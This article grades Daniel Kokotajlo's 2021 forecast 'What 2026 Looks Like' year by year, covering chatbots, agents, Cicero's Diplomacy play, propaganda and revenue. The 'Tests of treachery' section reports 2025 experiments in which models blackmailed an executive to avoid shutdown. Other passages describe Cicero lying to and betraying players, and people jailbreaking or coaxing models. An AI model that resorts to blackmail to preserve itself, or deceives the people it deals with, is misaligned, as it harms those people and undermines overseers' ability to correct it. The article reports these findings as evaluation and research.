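# How Daniel Kokotajlo and others graded his 2021 scenario "What 2026 Looks Like"

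## What did the 2021 scenario predict, and can it be graded?

*What 2026 looks like* is a year-by-year story about how artificial intelligence would develop from 2022 to 2026. Daniel Kokotajlo posted it on 6 August 2021 on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with people who worry about the risks of advanced AI. He was then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group. He later worked at OpenAI, founded the AI Futures Project and became lead author of AI 2027, a 2025 scenario that tells a similar story but continues to superintelligence. AI 2027 is much of the reason people still care how accurate the older story was. In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) asked him how much his record should increase her confidence in the newer forecast.

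In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released, the best-known language model was GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020. It continued whatever text a user typed in, often fluently, and a user could get it to draft an email or answer a question by phrasing the opening cleverly. It handled only text, and most people had never heard of it.

Kokotajlo wrote the story for a workshop on "vignettes", short, concrete accounts of how the future might go. He wrote a history of 2022, assumed that it had happened, wrote a history of 2023 on that assumption, and so on. He meant to continue until the story reached a singularity, extinction or utopia, but the chapter for 2027 never appeared. He worked forwards because he wanted each year to follow from the one before, whereas most authors know their ending and arrange events to reach it. He also thought that people arguing about AI in abstractions,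 such as "fast" or "slow" takeoff, often talked past one another, and that a story with dates and numbers would give them something definite to disagree with. He told Collier that he sees writing such stories as a complement to ordinary forecasting, in which people estimate the probability that a single event will happen by a given date.

One early reader suspected that writing the scenario year by year might determine how fast its events unfold. The reader suggested that if the same person wrote in two-year steps, they might tell much the same story over twice the time.

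### The story, year by year

In the 2022 chapter, OpenAI, Google, Facebook and DeepMind all have models about the size of GPT-3 that handle images as well as text, which they train further to work as chatbots. People enjoy the chatbots and pay for them, but hardly anyone relies on them for anything important. Programmers start building assistants out of language models, with little success so far, but excitement grows.

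In the scenario, by 2023 the largest models have about half a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. Excitement has become a frenzy, and investors pour money into startups whose products mostly don't work yet. Even so, revenue covers the cost of training within a year or so.

The scenario describes 2024 as a lull in which companies refine the models they have instead of training much bigger ones, and the public becomes less enthusiastic about chatbots. New factories begin to ease a chip shortage, while the United States and China fight over chips with export controls and tariffs. Governments, political campaigns and internet platforms increasingly use AI for propaganda and censorship.

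"What 2026 Looks Like" predicted that in 2025 AI would play Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, as well as human experts. Its builders would make a language model one component of a larger system and train the whole system by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). Developers would stop trying to make models larger and instead let them run for longer before answering. Safety researchers would set traps to test whether the models would betray people, but the results would be open to any interpretation.

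In 2026 the same technique produces AI assistants that do useful work. Investment surges and chips run short again, but the world economy grows no faster than before. The internet has split into rival ideological territories, each with its own censorship and propaganda. Hundreds of millions of people talk regularly to chatbots, which have learned to describe their feelings and grievances in whatever way users reward. Kokotajlo called this "chatbot class consciousness", after Marx.

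### Bureaucracies and notes to self

Kokotajlo uses "bureaucracy" to mean a program that combines many calls to language models into one system. In his example, a user asks for a USB stick. A small bureaucracy searches for one, perhaps compares prices and reviews, and buys it. A larger bureaucracy handles the user's requests and activates the smaller one when a request involves shopping. In the scenario's 2022 chapter, written prompts steer the language models inside a bureaucracy. By 2025, many of the components are neural networks in their own right, and developers train the whole system together. People now call such systems agent frameworks or scaffolds, and Kokotajlo told Collier that the concept is basically the same.

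Notes to self, now usually called chain of thought, are text that a model writes for its own later use. A language model produces text in small pieces, each of which takes one pass through the network. Kokotajlo compared each pass to a snap judgement. If the model writes down its intermediate steps, later passes can use them, and a series of snap judgements may add up to something more like reasoning.

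Both terms leave a grader some latitude, especially "bureaucracy". Kokotajlo used it for both a shopping script made of prompts and a jointly trained system of networks, which are quite different things to predict.

### Why the story resists scoring

Most of the scenario's claims are qualitative. In *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far*, Spicer (2025) searched the chapters for 2022 to 2024 for anything he could reasonably state as a prediction. For example, he turned a remark that the hype was building into "In 2022, the hype is building". This adds a date, but a grader still can't tell how much hype would make the prediction correct.

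Even the number of predictions is a matter of judgement. Spicer also had o3-mini, an OpenAI model, extract predictions from the text. It returned 29, of which Spicer accepted 23 as valid, and it found two that Spicer had missed. One sentence in the 2023 chapter covers the size of the largest models, what they cost, how long they take to train and how much of Nvidia's chip output they use. It could be counted as one claim or four, and the choice affects the overall percentage. If the cost turns out right and the training time wrong, someone who counts one claim will call it partly right, while someone who counts four will record a hit, a miss and two other results.

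Kokotajlo had meant the story to be more quantitative than it was. A draft summary for the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, described it as qualitative, so he added lines about world economic output and the computing power used in the most expensive training run. The figure for training compute in 2024, one of the easiest claims in the story to check, seems to date from that edit.

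The predictions are also hard to grade because they depend on one another. Each chapter takes the earlier ones as given, and the assistants of 2026 depend on the technique behind the Diplomacy player of 2025. If useful assistants arrive in 2026 by another route, the outcome is right but the mechanism is wrong, and the grader has to decide which of them Kokotajlo was predicting. The thirty-odd claims also amount to far fewer independent tests, since an author who correctly guessed that chatbots would catch on could get credit for the hype, the startups and the revenue.

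A long series of predictions is also very unlikely to come true in full. If a story makes 35 claims and its author is 90 per cent sure of each one, given that all the earlier ones have come true, the chance that the entire story comes true is 0.9 to the power of 35, or about 2.5 per cent. So even a good forecaster who writes at this length should expect mistakes. Kokotajlo told Collier that anyone who tells a full story will get a lot of it wrong.

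It is also unclear how strongly Kokotajlo believed the individual claims. The post was originally subtitled "Daniel's median future", but he later removed the subtitle. A single quantity such as training compute has a median, with half the probability above it and half below, but it is hard to say what the median of a plot would be. In the text he made a weaker claim, that he knew of no equally detailed trajectory that seemed clearly more plausible to him. He also admitted that at numerous points he had written something that seemed implausible because he could think of nothing better and needed to move on. He did not mark those points, so a grader can't separate the claims he believed from the ones he used to fill a gap.

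Kokotajlo gave no probabilities in the story, which makes it harder to grade. On 8 August 2021, two days after it was published, a reader asked how to apply a Brier score to it. The Brier score is a standard measure of forecasting accuracy. It is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80 per cent scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Kokotajlo answered that the story was far too imprecise to score.

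He was right about that. A grader could fill in the missing probabilities, but the score would then depend on which ones the grader chose. If 60 of 100 claims came true and the grader had treated every claim as a certainty, the average score would be 0.40, which is worse than the 0.25 that anyone can get by answering "50 per cent" to everything. If the grader had given every claim a 60 per cent probability, the same record would score 0.24, slightly better than that baseline.

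A grader can still take the scenario's claims one at a time and check whether each came true. A few should be fairly easy to grade, such as the claim about the compute used for the largest training run. For many others, the grade is one reader's opinion, as Kokotajlo has acknowledged. When Collier brought up Kokotajlo's forecast of how quickly new chip factories would appear, Kokotajlo agreed that he had probably overestimated the speed, but said that his predictions were not quantitative enough to judge how wrong they were.

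### The challenge to critics

Kokotajlo wrote in advance that he fully expected the real world to diverge quickly from the story. He asked anyone who cited this divergence as evidence against his judgement to show a trajectory they had written themselves in 2021. He said he would "bow deeply in respect" if it was about as detailed as his and more accurate.

Kokotajlo said he expected the world to diverge from his scenario, which is a fair warning not to read every sentence as a confident bet. But he didn't say how quickly it would diverge or in what respects, so almost any outcome is compatible with that expectation.

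The demand for a rival forecast is reasonable as a rule for comparing forecasters. A hit rate means little unless we know how other people would have done on the same questions. A critic who wrote nothing in 2021 took no risk of being wrong, and hindsight makes mistakes look more avoidable than they were.

But a prediction can be false even if nobody made a better one. If the chip shortage did not ease in 2024, the scenario was wrong to say it would, however badly other forecasters did. Read strictly, Kokotajlo never denied this, since his challenge was about his judgement rather than the truth of particular sentences. For the same reason, the challenge should not be used as a general defence of the story.

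His terms are also stricter than a fair comparison needs. A better story by anyone would show that someone could have done better, so it doesn't have to be the critic's own. And requiring equal detail excludes people who thought such details could not be foreseen. Somebody who declined in 2021 to guess how chatbots would talk about their feelings was exercising judgement too, perhaps good judgement. Admirers also need a rival story, because without one they can't use the hits to show that Kokotajlo did better than other well-informed people would have.

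One early commenter came close to taking up Kokotajlo's challenge. They said they spent half an hour listing predicted developments for each year from 2022 to 2026, several with thresholds that anyone could check. For instance, they expected the best models of 2024 to get only about 40 per cent on MATH, a set of difficult mathematics problems. Kokotajlo welcomed the list as exactly the sort of thing he had hoped to inspire, but it has much less detail than his story, probably too little to meet the condition he set.

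### When he graded himself

Kokotajlo's own verdicts are scattered over several years:

- Early 2022: a comment under the scenario on LessWrong.
- Late 2022: a review of the scenario on LessWrong, and replies to readers there.
- 2023: comments under the scenario on LessWrong, one of them from October.
- 2025: replies under Spicer's grading, which appeared on LessWrong on 24 February, and further comments under the scenario.
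- 2026: the interview with Collier in Asterisk's newsletter, Dagger, and comments under the scenario on LessWrong.

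## How did he grade his predictions about what AI systems would do?

### GPT-3's successors

The scenario opens in 2022, when GPT-3 is "finally obsolete" and four companies have giant models that learn from images and video as well as text. In November 2022, a commenter in a LessWrong thread about Cicero, Meta's Diplomacy player, marked both claims as failed, because the best model OpenAI offered to programmers was still a variant of GPT-3 and the giant multimodal models had not appeared. The commenter granted that some companies had better models in private. They also thought Kokotajlo had got bureaucracies "quite right", because much of that year's progress had come from clever prompts and from combining calls to a model.

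When a reader of his late-2022 review made a similar complaint, Kokotajlo first defended the word "obsolete". He said there was hardly any reason to use the original GPT-3 any more, and that GPT-3.5 had done much of what people credited to it. Then, in the comments under *What 2026 looks like*, he admitted that he had expected the public models of December 2022 to be somewhat better than they were.

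"A few months late" seems a fair grade for this prediction. OpenAI announced GPT-4, which accepts images as well as text, in March 2023, and said it had finished training the model the previous August. In the scenario the companies only "have" such models, so a lenient grader could count OpenAI's as on time. But Kokotajlo predicted that four companies would have them, and when he admitted the miss, he was judging by what the public could use.

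### Diplomacy

In Diplomacy, seven players each command a European power and fight over 34 supply centres. Before each turn they negotiate privately in pairs, then all submit their orders at once. Their promises aren't binding, but players can rarely advance alone, so they have to win the trust of people who know they may be lying.

Kokotajlo predicted that AI would reach the level of human experts at Diplomacy in 2025. Cicero roughly reached it in 2022. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) reports that Cicero played 40 games in an online league between August and October of that year. It took 25.8 per cent of the points on average, while its 82 human opponents averaged 12.4 per cent. An even split among seven players would be about 14 per cent. Cicero ranked in the top tenth of participants who played more than one game. The games were "blitz"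 games, which allowed only five minutes for each round of negotiation. In *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, one of Kokotajlo's co-authors on AI 2027, listed the 2025 date among the scenario's errors.

Cicero combines a language model with a planning engine. The language model has 2.7 billion parameters, about a sixty-fifth of GPT-3's size. Meta trained it on text from the internet and then on nearly 13 million messages from old games on webDiplomacy.net. The planning engine predicts what each player will do, given the board and the conversations so far, and picks the best response. It then passes the language model an "intent", meaning the moves Cicero plans to make and the moves it will try to get the other player to make. The language model writes a message to match, and filters throw out messages that are nonsensical, contradict the plan or give too much of it away.

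Only the planning engine learned by reinforcement learning. It played against itself without any conversation, because simulating the conversations would have cost too much. An agent that learns this way can become very good at playing with copies of itself and poor at playing with people, because it never learns what human allies expect. Meta's remedy was to assume that each player wants to maximise

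U = u − λD

Here u is the player's expected result, and D measures how far their strategy departs from the one predicted by a model that imitates human players. The number λ sets how much the departure matters, so a large λ keeps the predicted play close to human habit. When λ is small, the player pursues the best result even if no human would play that way.

Kokotajlo had foreseen the problem of overfitting to other AIs. The developers in his story solve it by building a website that attracts a million human players, while Meta used records of old games and the penalty described above. Cicero's design differed more from his story. It combined many learned components, so it was a bureaucracy of a kind, but its language model was small, handled only text and learned by imitation. Meta also didn't train the components together as one system, which the developers in his story do.

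That matters for the grade because the scenario's Diplomacy player is the prototype for the assistants of 2026, whereas very little later AI was based on Cicero. The commenter in the November thread thought that Cicero had arrived sooner than Kokotajlo predicted, but also that Diplomacy had turned out to be easier than he supposed. Cicero's early arrival is therefore weak evidence that AI as a whole was ahead of his schedule.

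### Did Cicero win only because nobody knew?

Kokotajlo conceded in December 2022 that he had overestimated how hard Diplomacy would be. In his defence, he said that Cicero won only because the humans didn't know they faced a bot, and that it was a highly specialised system with no general reasoning skills. He repeated the first point to Collier in 2026, calling the anonymity "kind of cheating". As he remembered it, Meta's tests had suggested that people who knew a player was an AI could "jailbreak" it into giving up its resources.

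He is right that the players didn't know an AI was in their particular game. Bakhtin and colleagues did not tell them until the research was over, and only one player voiced a suspicion, in the chat after a game. Meta's reasons for not telling them were a little different from the ones he remembered. Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022), in *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, explained that they wanted to see whether Cicero could pass as human, and that they expected people to be biased for or against cooperating with a known bot. In earlier experiments without dialogue, several players had said that they tried to identify the AI in order to attack it. So Meta did worry about what players would do if they knew, but this explanation mentions the risk that they would gang up on Cicero, not that they would talk it out of its supply centres.

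Others thought at the time that anonymity helped Cicero a great deal. In *On the Diplomacy AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz analysed a demonstration game in which one human knowingly played against six copies of Cicero. The copies hardly ever retaliated after a betrayal. This would not hurt Cicero in anonymous games, because people assume that anyone they betray might retaliate. Once the human began asking what a bot would do, his position improved considerably. Mowshowitz also thought that five-minute turns favoured Cicero, which can write detailed messages to six people at once, and he did not expect it to do well at a world championship with full-length turns. One of Cicero's developers replied on LessWrong that the team had built it for anonymous games, and that it should play a more mixed, less exploitable strategy if its identity is known.

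A later experiment tested the defence fairly directly. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran 24 games in which two to four people played and copies of Cicero took the remaining seats. They told the players beforehand that a computer was taking part, allowed ten minutes a turn instead of five, and asked them to guess who was human. The players got fairly good at this, with their average F-score (a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect) rising from 0.58 after the first turn to 0.81 by the end. As Meta had feared, they also treated the bots worse than they treated each other. They marked 273 of their own messages to Cicero as lies, compared with 45 to other people.

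Cicero still won 20 of the 24 games. It held 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 games if every seat had been equally likely to win. Two humans playing against five copies of Cicero also face a different situation from six humans playing against one, and nobody in these experiments had hours to negotiate. Even so, Kokotajlo's claim that Cicero won only because people didn't know they were playing against an AI is too strong, and evidence against it had existed for about two years by 2026.

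His other defence holds up better. When Wongkamjan and colleagues had copies of Cicero play one another, the best form of communication they tried added about 0.2 supply centres, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Playing as France instead of Russia added 2.8. In the games with people, humans changed another human's planned move in 21 per cent of their attempts, while Cicero did so in 11 per cent of its attempts. Cicero won mostly by moving its pieces well, the kind of skill game-playing AI already had before language models.

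Kokotajlo also wrote that nobody would care if Diplomacy AIs lied about betrayal, because "they are literally trained to lie". Meta instead trained the model that links messages to moves on games where the players seemed truthful, and had Cicero base its messages on the moves it intended at the time. *AI Deception* (2023), a survey of cases in which AI systems misled people, nevertheless gives examples of Cicero breaking agreements and telling outright lies. In one, Cicero, playing France, plotted with Germany to trick England. Cicero broke agreements partly because it could promise a move it intended to make and then find a better one.

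Kokotajlo only gradually gave up the larger idea behind his Diplomacy prediction, that training on games would lead to agents. In his late-2022 review he wrote that Diplomacy had arrived sooner but in a "less generalizeable" way, "so whatever", which left open the possibility that games would still lead to agents. In 2025, when a reader asked in the comments on *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* what he would change about his last two chapters, he said mainly that he would put less emphasis on video games, both as a product and as a training environment. By 2026 he was telling Collier that the route had been "totally wrong". He had expected companies to merge the game-playing AI of the 2010s with language models by having the models play games. Companies did combine the two, but they did it by training the models with reinforcement learning on problems in mathematics, coding and web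 research.

### From chatbots to assistants

Kokotajlo is proudest of predicting the order in which things happened. He told Collier that the scenario describes AI moving from text predictors to text generators, then to chain of thought and then to agents, and that he had "basically called all of those transitions" and roughly when they would come. He said he had simply kept asking what the obvious next step would be, and had been somewhat lucky with the exact years.

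In his late-2022 review, Kokotajlo wrote that a month earlier he had felt "mildly bad" about building the story around chatbots. Then OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the public's reaction persuaded him that things were on trend.

The prediction about notes to self is harder to date. In the 2024 chapter, they work much less well than people had hoped, because the models get distracted and drift into gibberish. In the 2025 chapter, it is popular to let models run longer before they answer. OpenAI released o1, which it had trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length in text, in September 2024. Kokotajlo was therefore a little too pessimistic about 2024, but he was off by only four months on a guess made three years ahead.

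These predictions were not obvious to everyone even in December 2022, when a critic on LessWrong went through the scenario year by year. The critic complained that, with 2022 nearly over, they still couldn't get a GPT model to order them a USB stick. Kokotajlo replied that in his story people only dream of this in 2022, and that he expected it to "work fine by 2024". The critic doubted that such systems would do any task autonomously, and expected bureaucracies to get lost whenever a job needed much context.

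Kokotajlo turned out to be much more accurate in that exchange, though he was slightly early about the USB stick. In October 2024 Anthropic let developers try a model that could operate a computer, and in January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, which could shop through a web browser. Both made plenty of mistakes. In 2026 Kokotajlo told Collier that good agents had started to arrive in 2025, as he had predicted, and that 2026 was "the year of the AI assistant". Collier thought the prediction for 2026 was "very spot-on".

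How much credit he deserves for the last step depends on what counts as a bureaucracy. In 2025 a reader told him that bureaucracies seemed less central than in the story, and that agent frameworks and RAG pipelines were getting more attention. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means looking up documents and giving them to a model along with the question.) Kokotajlo mostly agreed, but said that these were examples of what he had meant by bureaucracies, and that he had just picked a clumsy name that never caught on.

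This is fair for agent frameworks. In a typical one, a model divides a job among other models, and another model may check the results, which is very close to his shopping assistant. He also predicted that the first "prompt programming libraries" would appear in 2022, and LangChain, a popular library for chaining calls to language models, came out that October. RAG fits the idea of a bureaucracy less well, because a simple pipeline may call the model only once.

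Another problem is that the 2025 chapter has experts competing to invent "cleverer and cleverer bureaucracy designs", whereas many of the agents that appeared that year owed more to the training of a single model than to any arrangement of several. The program around the model can be little more than a loop that runs it, carries out the command it produces and feeds back the result. Such a loop meets Kokotajlo's definition because it combines many calls to a model, but so does nearly every program built on a language model, so he deserves little credit for meeting it. When he listed for Collier the transitions that AI 2027 adds to the older story, he included the move to "really large bureaucracies" of many agents working together, so by his own account bureaucracies on that scale belong to the later forecast.

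He correctly predicted working AI assistants and roughly when they would arrive. He was also broadly right that they would be built from many model calls and trained by reinforcement learning. He was wrong that they would grow out of work on the game Diplomacy, and he overestimated how much the design of the "bureaucracy", his term for the arrangement of those calls, would matter.

### Video games

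In the 2026 chapter, users can download an AI companion that plays video games with them online and chats intelligently about the game. Each month, a new version comes out that can play more games. Kokotajlo told Collier that he got this prediction wrong. He had reasoned that AI could already play video games, so companies would only need to add games to the training data. He hadn't considered how expensive it would be for a language model to process the images, especially in a game that runs in real time. He also thought the feature would bring in little extra revenue, and said he should have done "more napkin math about the business side".

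A rough calculation supports him. Suppose one image takes up 1,000 tokens (the small pieces into which a model's input is divided) and the model processes two images of the game per second. An hour of play then takes 7.2 million tokens. At a dollar per million, a subscriber who pays $20 a month would use up the fee in under three hours. These figures are illustrative, and a cheaper model or a slower game would change them a lot, but text chat costs a tiny fraction of this.

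Cost may not be the whole explanation, though. Kokotajlo seems to have underestimated the difficulty as well as the cost. In 2025 Anthropic had its Claude model play *Pokémon Red* on a public livestream. The game is made for children and, because it is turn-based, doesn't require speed, but Claude still got stuck for long stretches.

### Tests of treachery

In the scenario's 2025 chapter, safety researchers set traps for AIs, and some of the AIs press "kill all humans" buttons. The media get excited, but the results are inconclusive because other researchers can contrive situations in which the AIs refuse. Collier said this "certainly happened a lot in 2025", and Kokotajlo agreed.

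The best-known case fits the description closely. In June 2025 Anthropic published experiments in which models from several companies, placed in a fictional firm, often blackmailed an executive who was about to shut them down. Newspapers covered the experiments widely, and people argued over whether such an artificial set-up showed anything about how the models would behave in real use. This is one of Kokotajlo's more impressive correct predictions, because he described both the research method and the reaction four years in advance.

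His story also includes what he called a control group, an AI that explains that Islam is true. He told Collier that he had briefly tried to get ChatGPT to do this and mostly succeeded, after "a lot of coaxing". He argued that if people can get a model to say anything, its pressing a terrible button may not mean much. The comparison is a good objection to experiments in which the researchers push the model towards the bad behaviour. It is weaker when a model resorts to blackmail that nobody suggested, so the scenario's summary of AI behaviour as "whimsical bullshit" is too dismissive of the better experiments.

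The same chapter makes a smaller, more checkable prediction that at least one LessWrong post with more than 100 karma (the site's score from readers' votes) would turn out to be mostly the work of an AI. When Collier asked about it, Kokotajlo didn't think it had happened, and neither could remember a case. The prediction probably failed, but neither had searched, and an author who didn't disclose using AI might never have been found out.

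### Chatbots on their own feelings

The last claim, about "chatbot class consciousness", is the strangest. Kokotajlo predicted that chatbots would talk about what was painful or pleasant for them, complain that the system was rigged and say that they longed for humans and AIs to live together in utopia. He said they would not end up insisting that neural networks have no feelings, because users would find that boring.

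In 2026 he called this "partly right, partly wrong". He told Collier that companies had begun with flat denials, as he expected, but had not kept them up. Companies were now trying different personalities for their models. Anthropic had written a constitution for Claude and put a lot of effort into its character, xAI presented Grok as truth-seeking, and OpenAI treated its model more as a tool.

He gives himself slightly too much credit here. In *What 2026 looks like*, chatbots start out by saying "all sorts of different things", often inconsistently. Companies that forbid their chatbots to claim feelings appear in the 2026 part of the story, as a minority with dull products. It is hard to find a prediction that denial would come first. The story does include a good guess about the compromise that would follow, in which chatbots must tell users that the question is speculative and controversial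 before discussing their "feeling-analogues". That is closer to how Claude talks about the subject than either flat denial or a manifesto.

Kokotajlo had expected the market to push companies away from boring denials, but Collier thought Anthropic and xAI had chosen their chatbots' personalities out of conviction. Anthropic, for instance, did not want to make Claude deny having feelings because the denial might be false or become false. She also doubted that customers were choosing chatbots for their personalities, since Claude sold mainly to businesses and programmers, and people used Grok mostly on Twitter. Kokotajlo answered that the market could still reward one of these choices and lead other companies to copy it. But he accepted that he had probably put too much weight on market forces, and said the rest of 2026 would be informative.

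They also discussed "spiralism", a fad of the previous summer in which chatbots and their users developed a shared, quasi-mystical story about what the chatbots were. Collier thought it was the closest match to Kokotajlo's prediction, though not an exact one. Kokotajlo considered it a good example but did not give himself full credit, because he had not foreseen that people's posts about such conversations would enter the training data and reinforce the behaviour. His story does leave this out. In it, viral excerpts lead millions of users to ask similar questions, but the posts never enter the training data.

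## How did he grade his predictions about politics, business and society?

### Propaganda

Propaganda is the largest failure Kokotajlo concedes. In the scenario's 2024 chapter, Russia and other states use language models to produce much more propaganda, and fake grassroots support boosts much of the political material on Twitter and Reddit. Websites already tested rival headlines to see which got more clicks. His more original prediction was that they would also have language models write many versions of the text, and train the models on the results. Some organisations would then train for opinions instead of clicks, by polling people to find out which content moved them towards opinion X and rewarding the model for producing more of it.

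In the story, political campaigns do this a lot before "Harris' election" in 2024, which Kamala Harris actually lost. Platforms also do it. A newsfeed algorithm is rewarded partly for making users less likely to post something worth censoring in the next 48 hours, and chatbots are rewarded partly for persuading people to hold "better views". By 2026 the technique has improved "surprisingly fast", and a patchwork of badly enforced laws hardly limits its use.

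He had been less worried a year before he wrote this. In *Persuasion Tools*, Kokotajlo (2020) expected progress to be slow and defences to improve alongside it, so that people's collective reasoning would get worse, but not massively.

In late 2022, Kokotajlo wrote under *What 2026 looks like* that he was "a bit less concerned" about AI propaganda, though he wasn't sure why. He thought it was too early to tell whether reality was diverging from the story. The critic who had complained about the USB stick agreed that governments and companies would produce plenty of propaganda, but expected the public to grow cynical and therefore resistant to it. The critic also thought that societies change much more slowly than the scenario implied. Kokotajlo replied that he had probably come to agree.

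In April 2025 Alexander wrote in *Introducing AI 2027* that the rise in AI propaganda had "failed to materialize". Kokotajlo was less definite in 2026. He told Collier that he had "basically missed this", and that AI propaganda had happened but less than he had feared. Later in the interview he said that the effect might be exactly as big as he had predicted without anyone realising it, or might be negligible. He finally agreed that he was "probably just wrong about this overall", though he was still uncertain.

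### Why it might have failed

Kokotajlo's usual explanation is that governments, parties and companies have been slower to use the technology for bad purposes than he feared, but he told Collier that he now doubts this. Some propagandists did take it up. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, studied a propaganda site with ties to Russia that had adopted generative AI, though they note that it has been hard to establish how useful such tools are in real campaigns.

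He also suggested that he had extrapolated from the politics of 2021. Many technology companies then seemed to be openly on the left and to moderate their platforms accordingly, so he expected them to keep doing so with better tools. Instead the practice became "uncool", some companies switched to supporting Donald Trump, and others became more neutral. That could explain why the censorship half of the prediction failed, but it doesn't explain much about election campaigns or the Russian government, because they didn't need technology companies to share their politics.

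Collier offered two other reasons. It is hard to change people's core political beliefs, and it has proved hard to build a partisan model. xAI tried with Grok and had only limited success. Models from different companies, even Chinese ones, tend to give similar answers to many controversial questions, perhaps because they are trained on similar texts.

Kokotajlo found this plausible but thought she was looking in the wrong place. A company that wanted people to vote Republican would give its chatbot "a very slight tilt", and outsiders would see no egregious answers, only a gradual change in the users. He didn't believe any company was doing this, because nobody had blown the whistle. Building such a chatbot would also be a substantial technical problem, since the company would have to measure whether it was influencing each user and turn the measurement into a reward.

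### Could the effect be large but unseen?

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested something very close to the mechanism in the story. In the study, 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 language models about a political issue, and rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. On average, talking to a persuading model moved participants 9.4 points further than people in a control group.

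The researchers then used 56,283 of these conversations to train a reward model, a second network that predicts how much a reply will change the listener's mind. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one the reward model scored highest. This added 2.3 points to the effect of two open models. The smaller one, with 8 billion parameters, rose from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only about 0.6 points.

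So Kokotajlo was right that developers could train AI on measured changes of opinion, and it doesn't take a big company to do it. But this training made models only modestly more persuasive. Telling a model to argue with facts and evidence added just as much (2.3 points over a plain instruction to be persuasive), and tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. The technical obstacle he described to Collier also remains for anyone who wants to work in secret. Hackenburg and colleagues could measure influence because they paid people to report their opinions twice, whereas a platform that wanted to hide what it was doing would have to infer people's opinions.

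After a month, 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports further experiments in which conversations with AI had sizeable effects on political behaviour. The outcomes measured included signing real petitions.

Reaching people is harder. The conversations in the British study lasted nine minutes on average, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to spend that long arguing about politics with a machine. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) estimates from simulations that persuading one voter with a chatbot costs $48 to $74, including the cost of getting the voter to talk to it, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. Saving a quarter to a half would help a campaign, but it is far from the upheaval in the scenario.

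This limit applies much less to the companies that run popular chatbots, because their users come without any advertising. A slight tilt of the kind Kokotajlo described could therefore reach a huge audience, and neither the experiments nor the simulations can rule this out.

An influence so subtle that nobody has detected it would not make the prediction correct, because the scenario describes conspicuous consequences of propaganda. A bipartisan movement forms to oppose it, governments pass laws against it, and people look back on 2021 as a golden age of open discussion. "Probably just wrong" is therefore the better of his two verdicts.

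### The divided internet

In the scenario, the internet is divided into four territories, ruled by the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Vladimir Putin. Most people stay inside one of them and adopt its opinions. The split is partly caused by AI, because the AI systems that censor and persuade are expensive to build, so small firms rent them from a giant such as Google and accept its politics. Mormons respond by creating a "Christian Coalition" stack, with its own email client, social network, payment processor and news aggregator. The stack is full of bugs, and its propaganda runs on old models.

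In February 2025 Kokotajlo replied to a reader under *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* that "the thing with the Mormons totally didn't happen". But he said that perhaps things were "basically on track lol", since Elon Musk had bought Twitter and Trump had created Truth Social. He then noted, as a counterexample, that plenty of leftists still used Twitter.

By 2026 he no longer suggested that things were on track. He told Collier that the prediction had failed, and that he would have claimed success only if the split between X and Bluesky, a rival network popular with the left, had gone further. When Collier pointed out that Gab, Truth Social and Bluesky did exist, he conceded that they hadn't needed help from AI.

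The later verdict is right. Gab, a social network popular with the far right, dates from 2016, so a forecaster in 2021 deserves little credit for expecting more sites like it. None of these companies built a full stack either, and people who post on Truth Social still use the same email services and payment processors as everyone else.

The prediction looks better in countries outside the West, which he and Collier hardly discussed. China has blocked Facebook and Twitter since 2009. Russia blocked Facebook and Instagram in March 2022, after it invaded Ukraine, and has since pushed its citizens towards a state-backed messaging app. Both countries do have separate internet territories, but their governments created them with laws and blocking equipment, and the cost of training neural networks played no part.

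### Revenue and training costs

Kokotajlo did much better on business. He predicted that revenue in 2023 would repay training costs of hundreds of millions of dollars within a year or so, and Collier counted this as correct. She said that training costs had passed $100 million and that by the end of 2023 OpenAI's annualised revenue (roughly, the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve) was more than $2 billion. At that rate, revenue would match the cost of a $100 million training run in under three weeks and a $500 million run in three months. Spicer considered the prediction one of the scenario's most impressive.

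In the April 2025 podcast interview *2027 Intelligence Explosion*, Kokotajlo told Patel that most people who followed the field had underestimated both how fast AI would improve and how fast it would spread. His example was the economist Robin Hanson, who, as Kokotajlo remembered it, had bet that AI would bring in less than a billion dollars by 2025.

Kokotajlo predicted only that revenue would cover the cost of training the best models, and he was right about that, at least for OpenAI. A company can cover that cost and still lose a great deal of money on staff, experiments and the computers that serve its users. The New York Times reported in September 2024 that OpenAI expected to lose about $5 billion that year on revenue of $3.7 billion.

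The day after he posted the scenario, he predicted that the world market for chatbots would grow faster than the roughly 30 per cent a year forecast in an article he had come across. The article put the market at about $2 billion a year, so five years of growth at 30 per cent would have brought it to about $7.4 billion in 2026. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* (Fortune, December 2026) put OpenAI's annualised revenue alone at about $50 billion. Some of that comes from coding tools and other products that a market analyst in 2021 wouldn't have called chatbots, but the margin is too wide for this to matter much.

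### Export controls and chip factories

The scenario puts a chip battle between the United States and China in its 2024 chapter, but the main American controls on advanced chips came in October 2022. *Introducing AI 2027* lists the date among the scenario's errors, while Collier credited Kokotajlo with predicting the battle.

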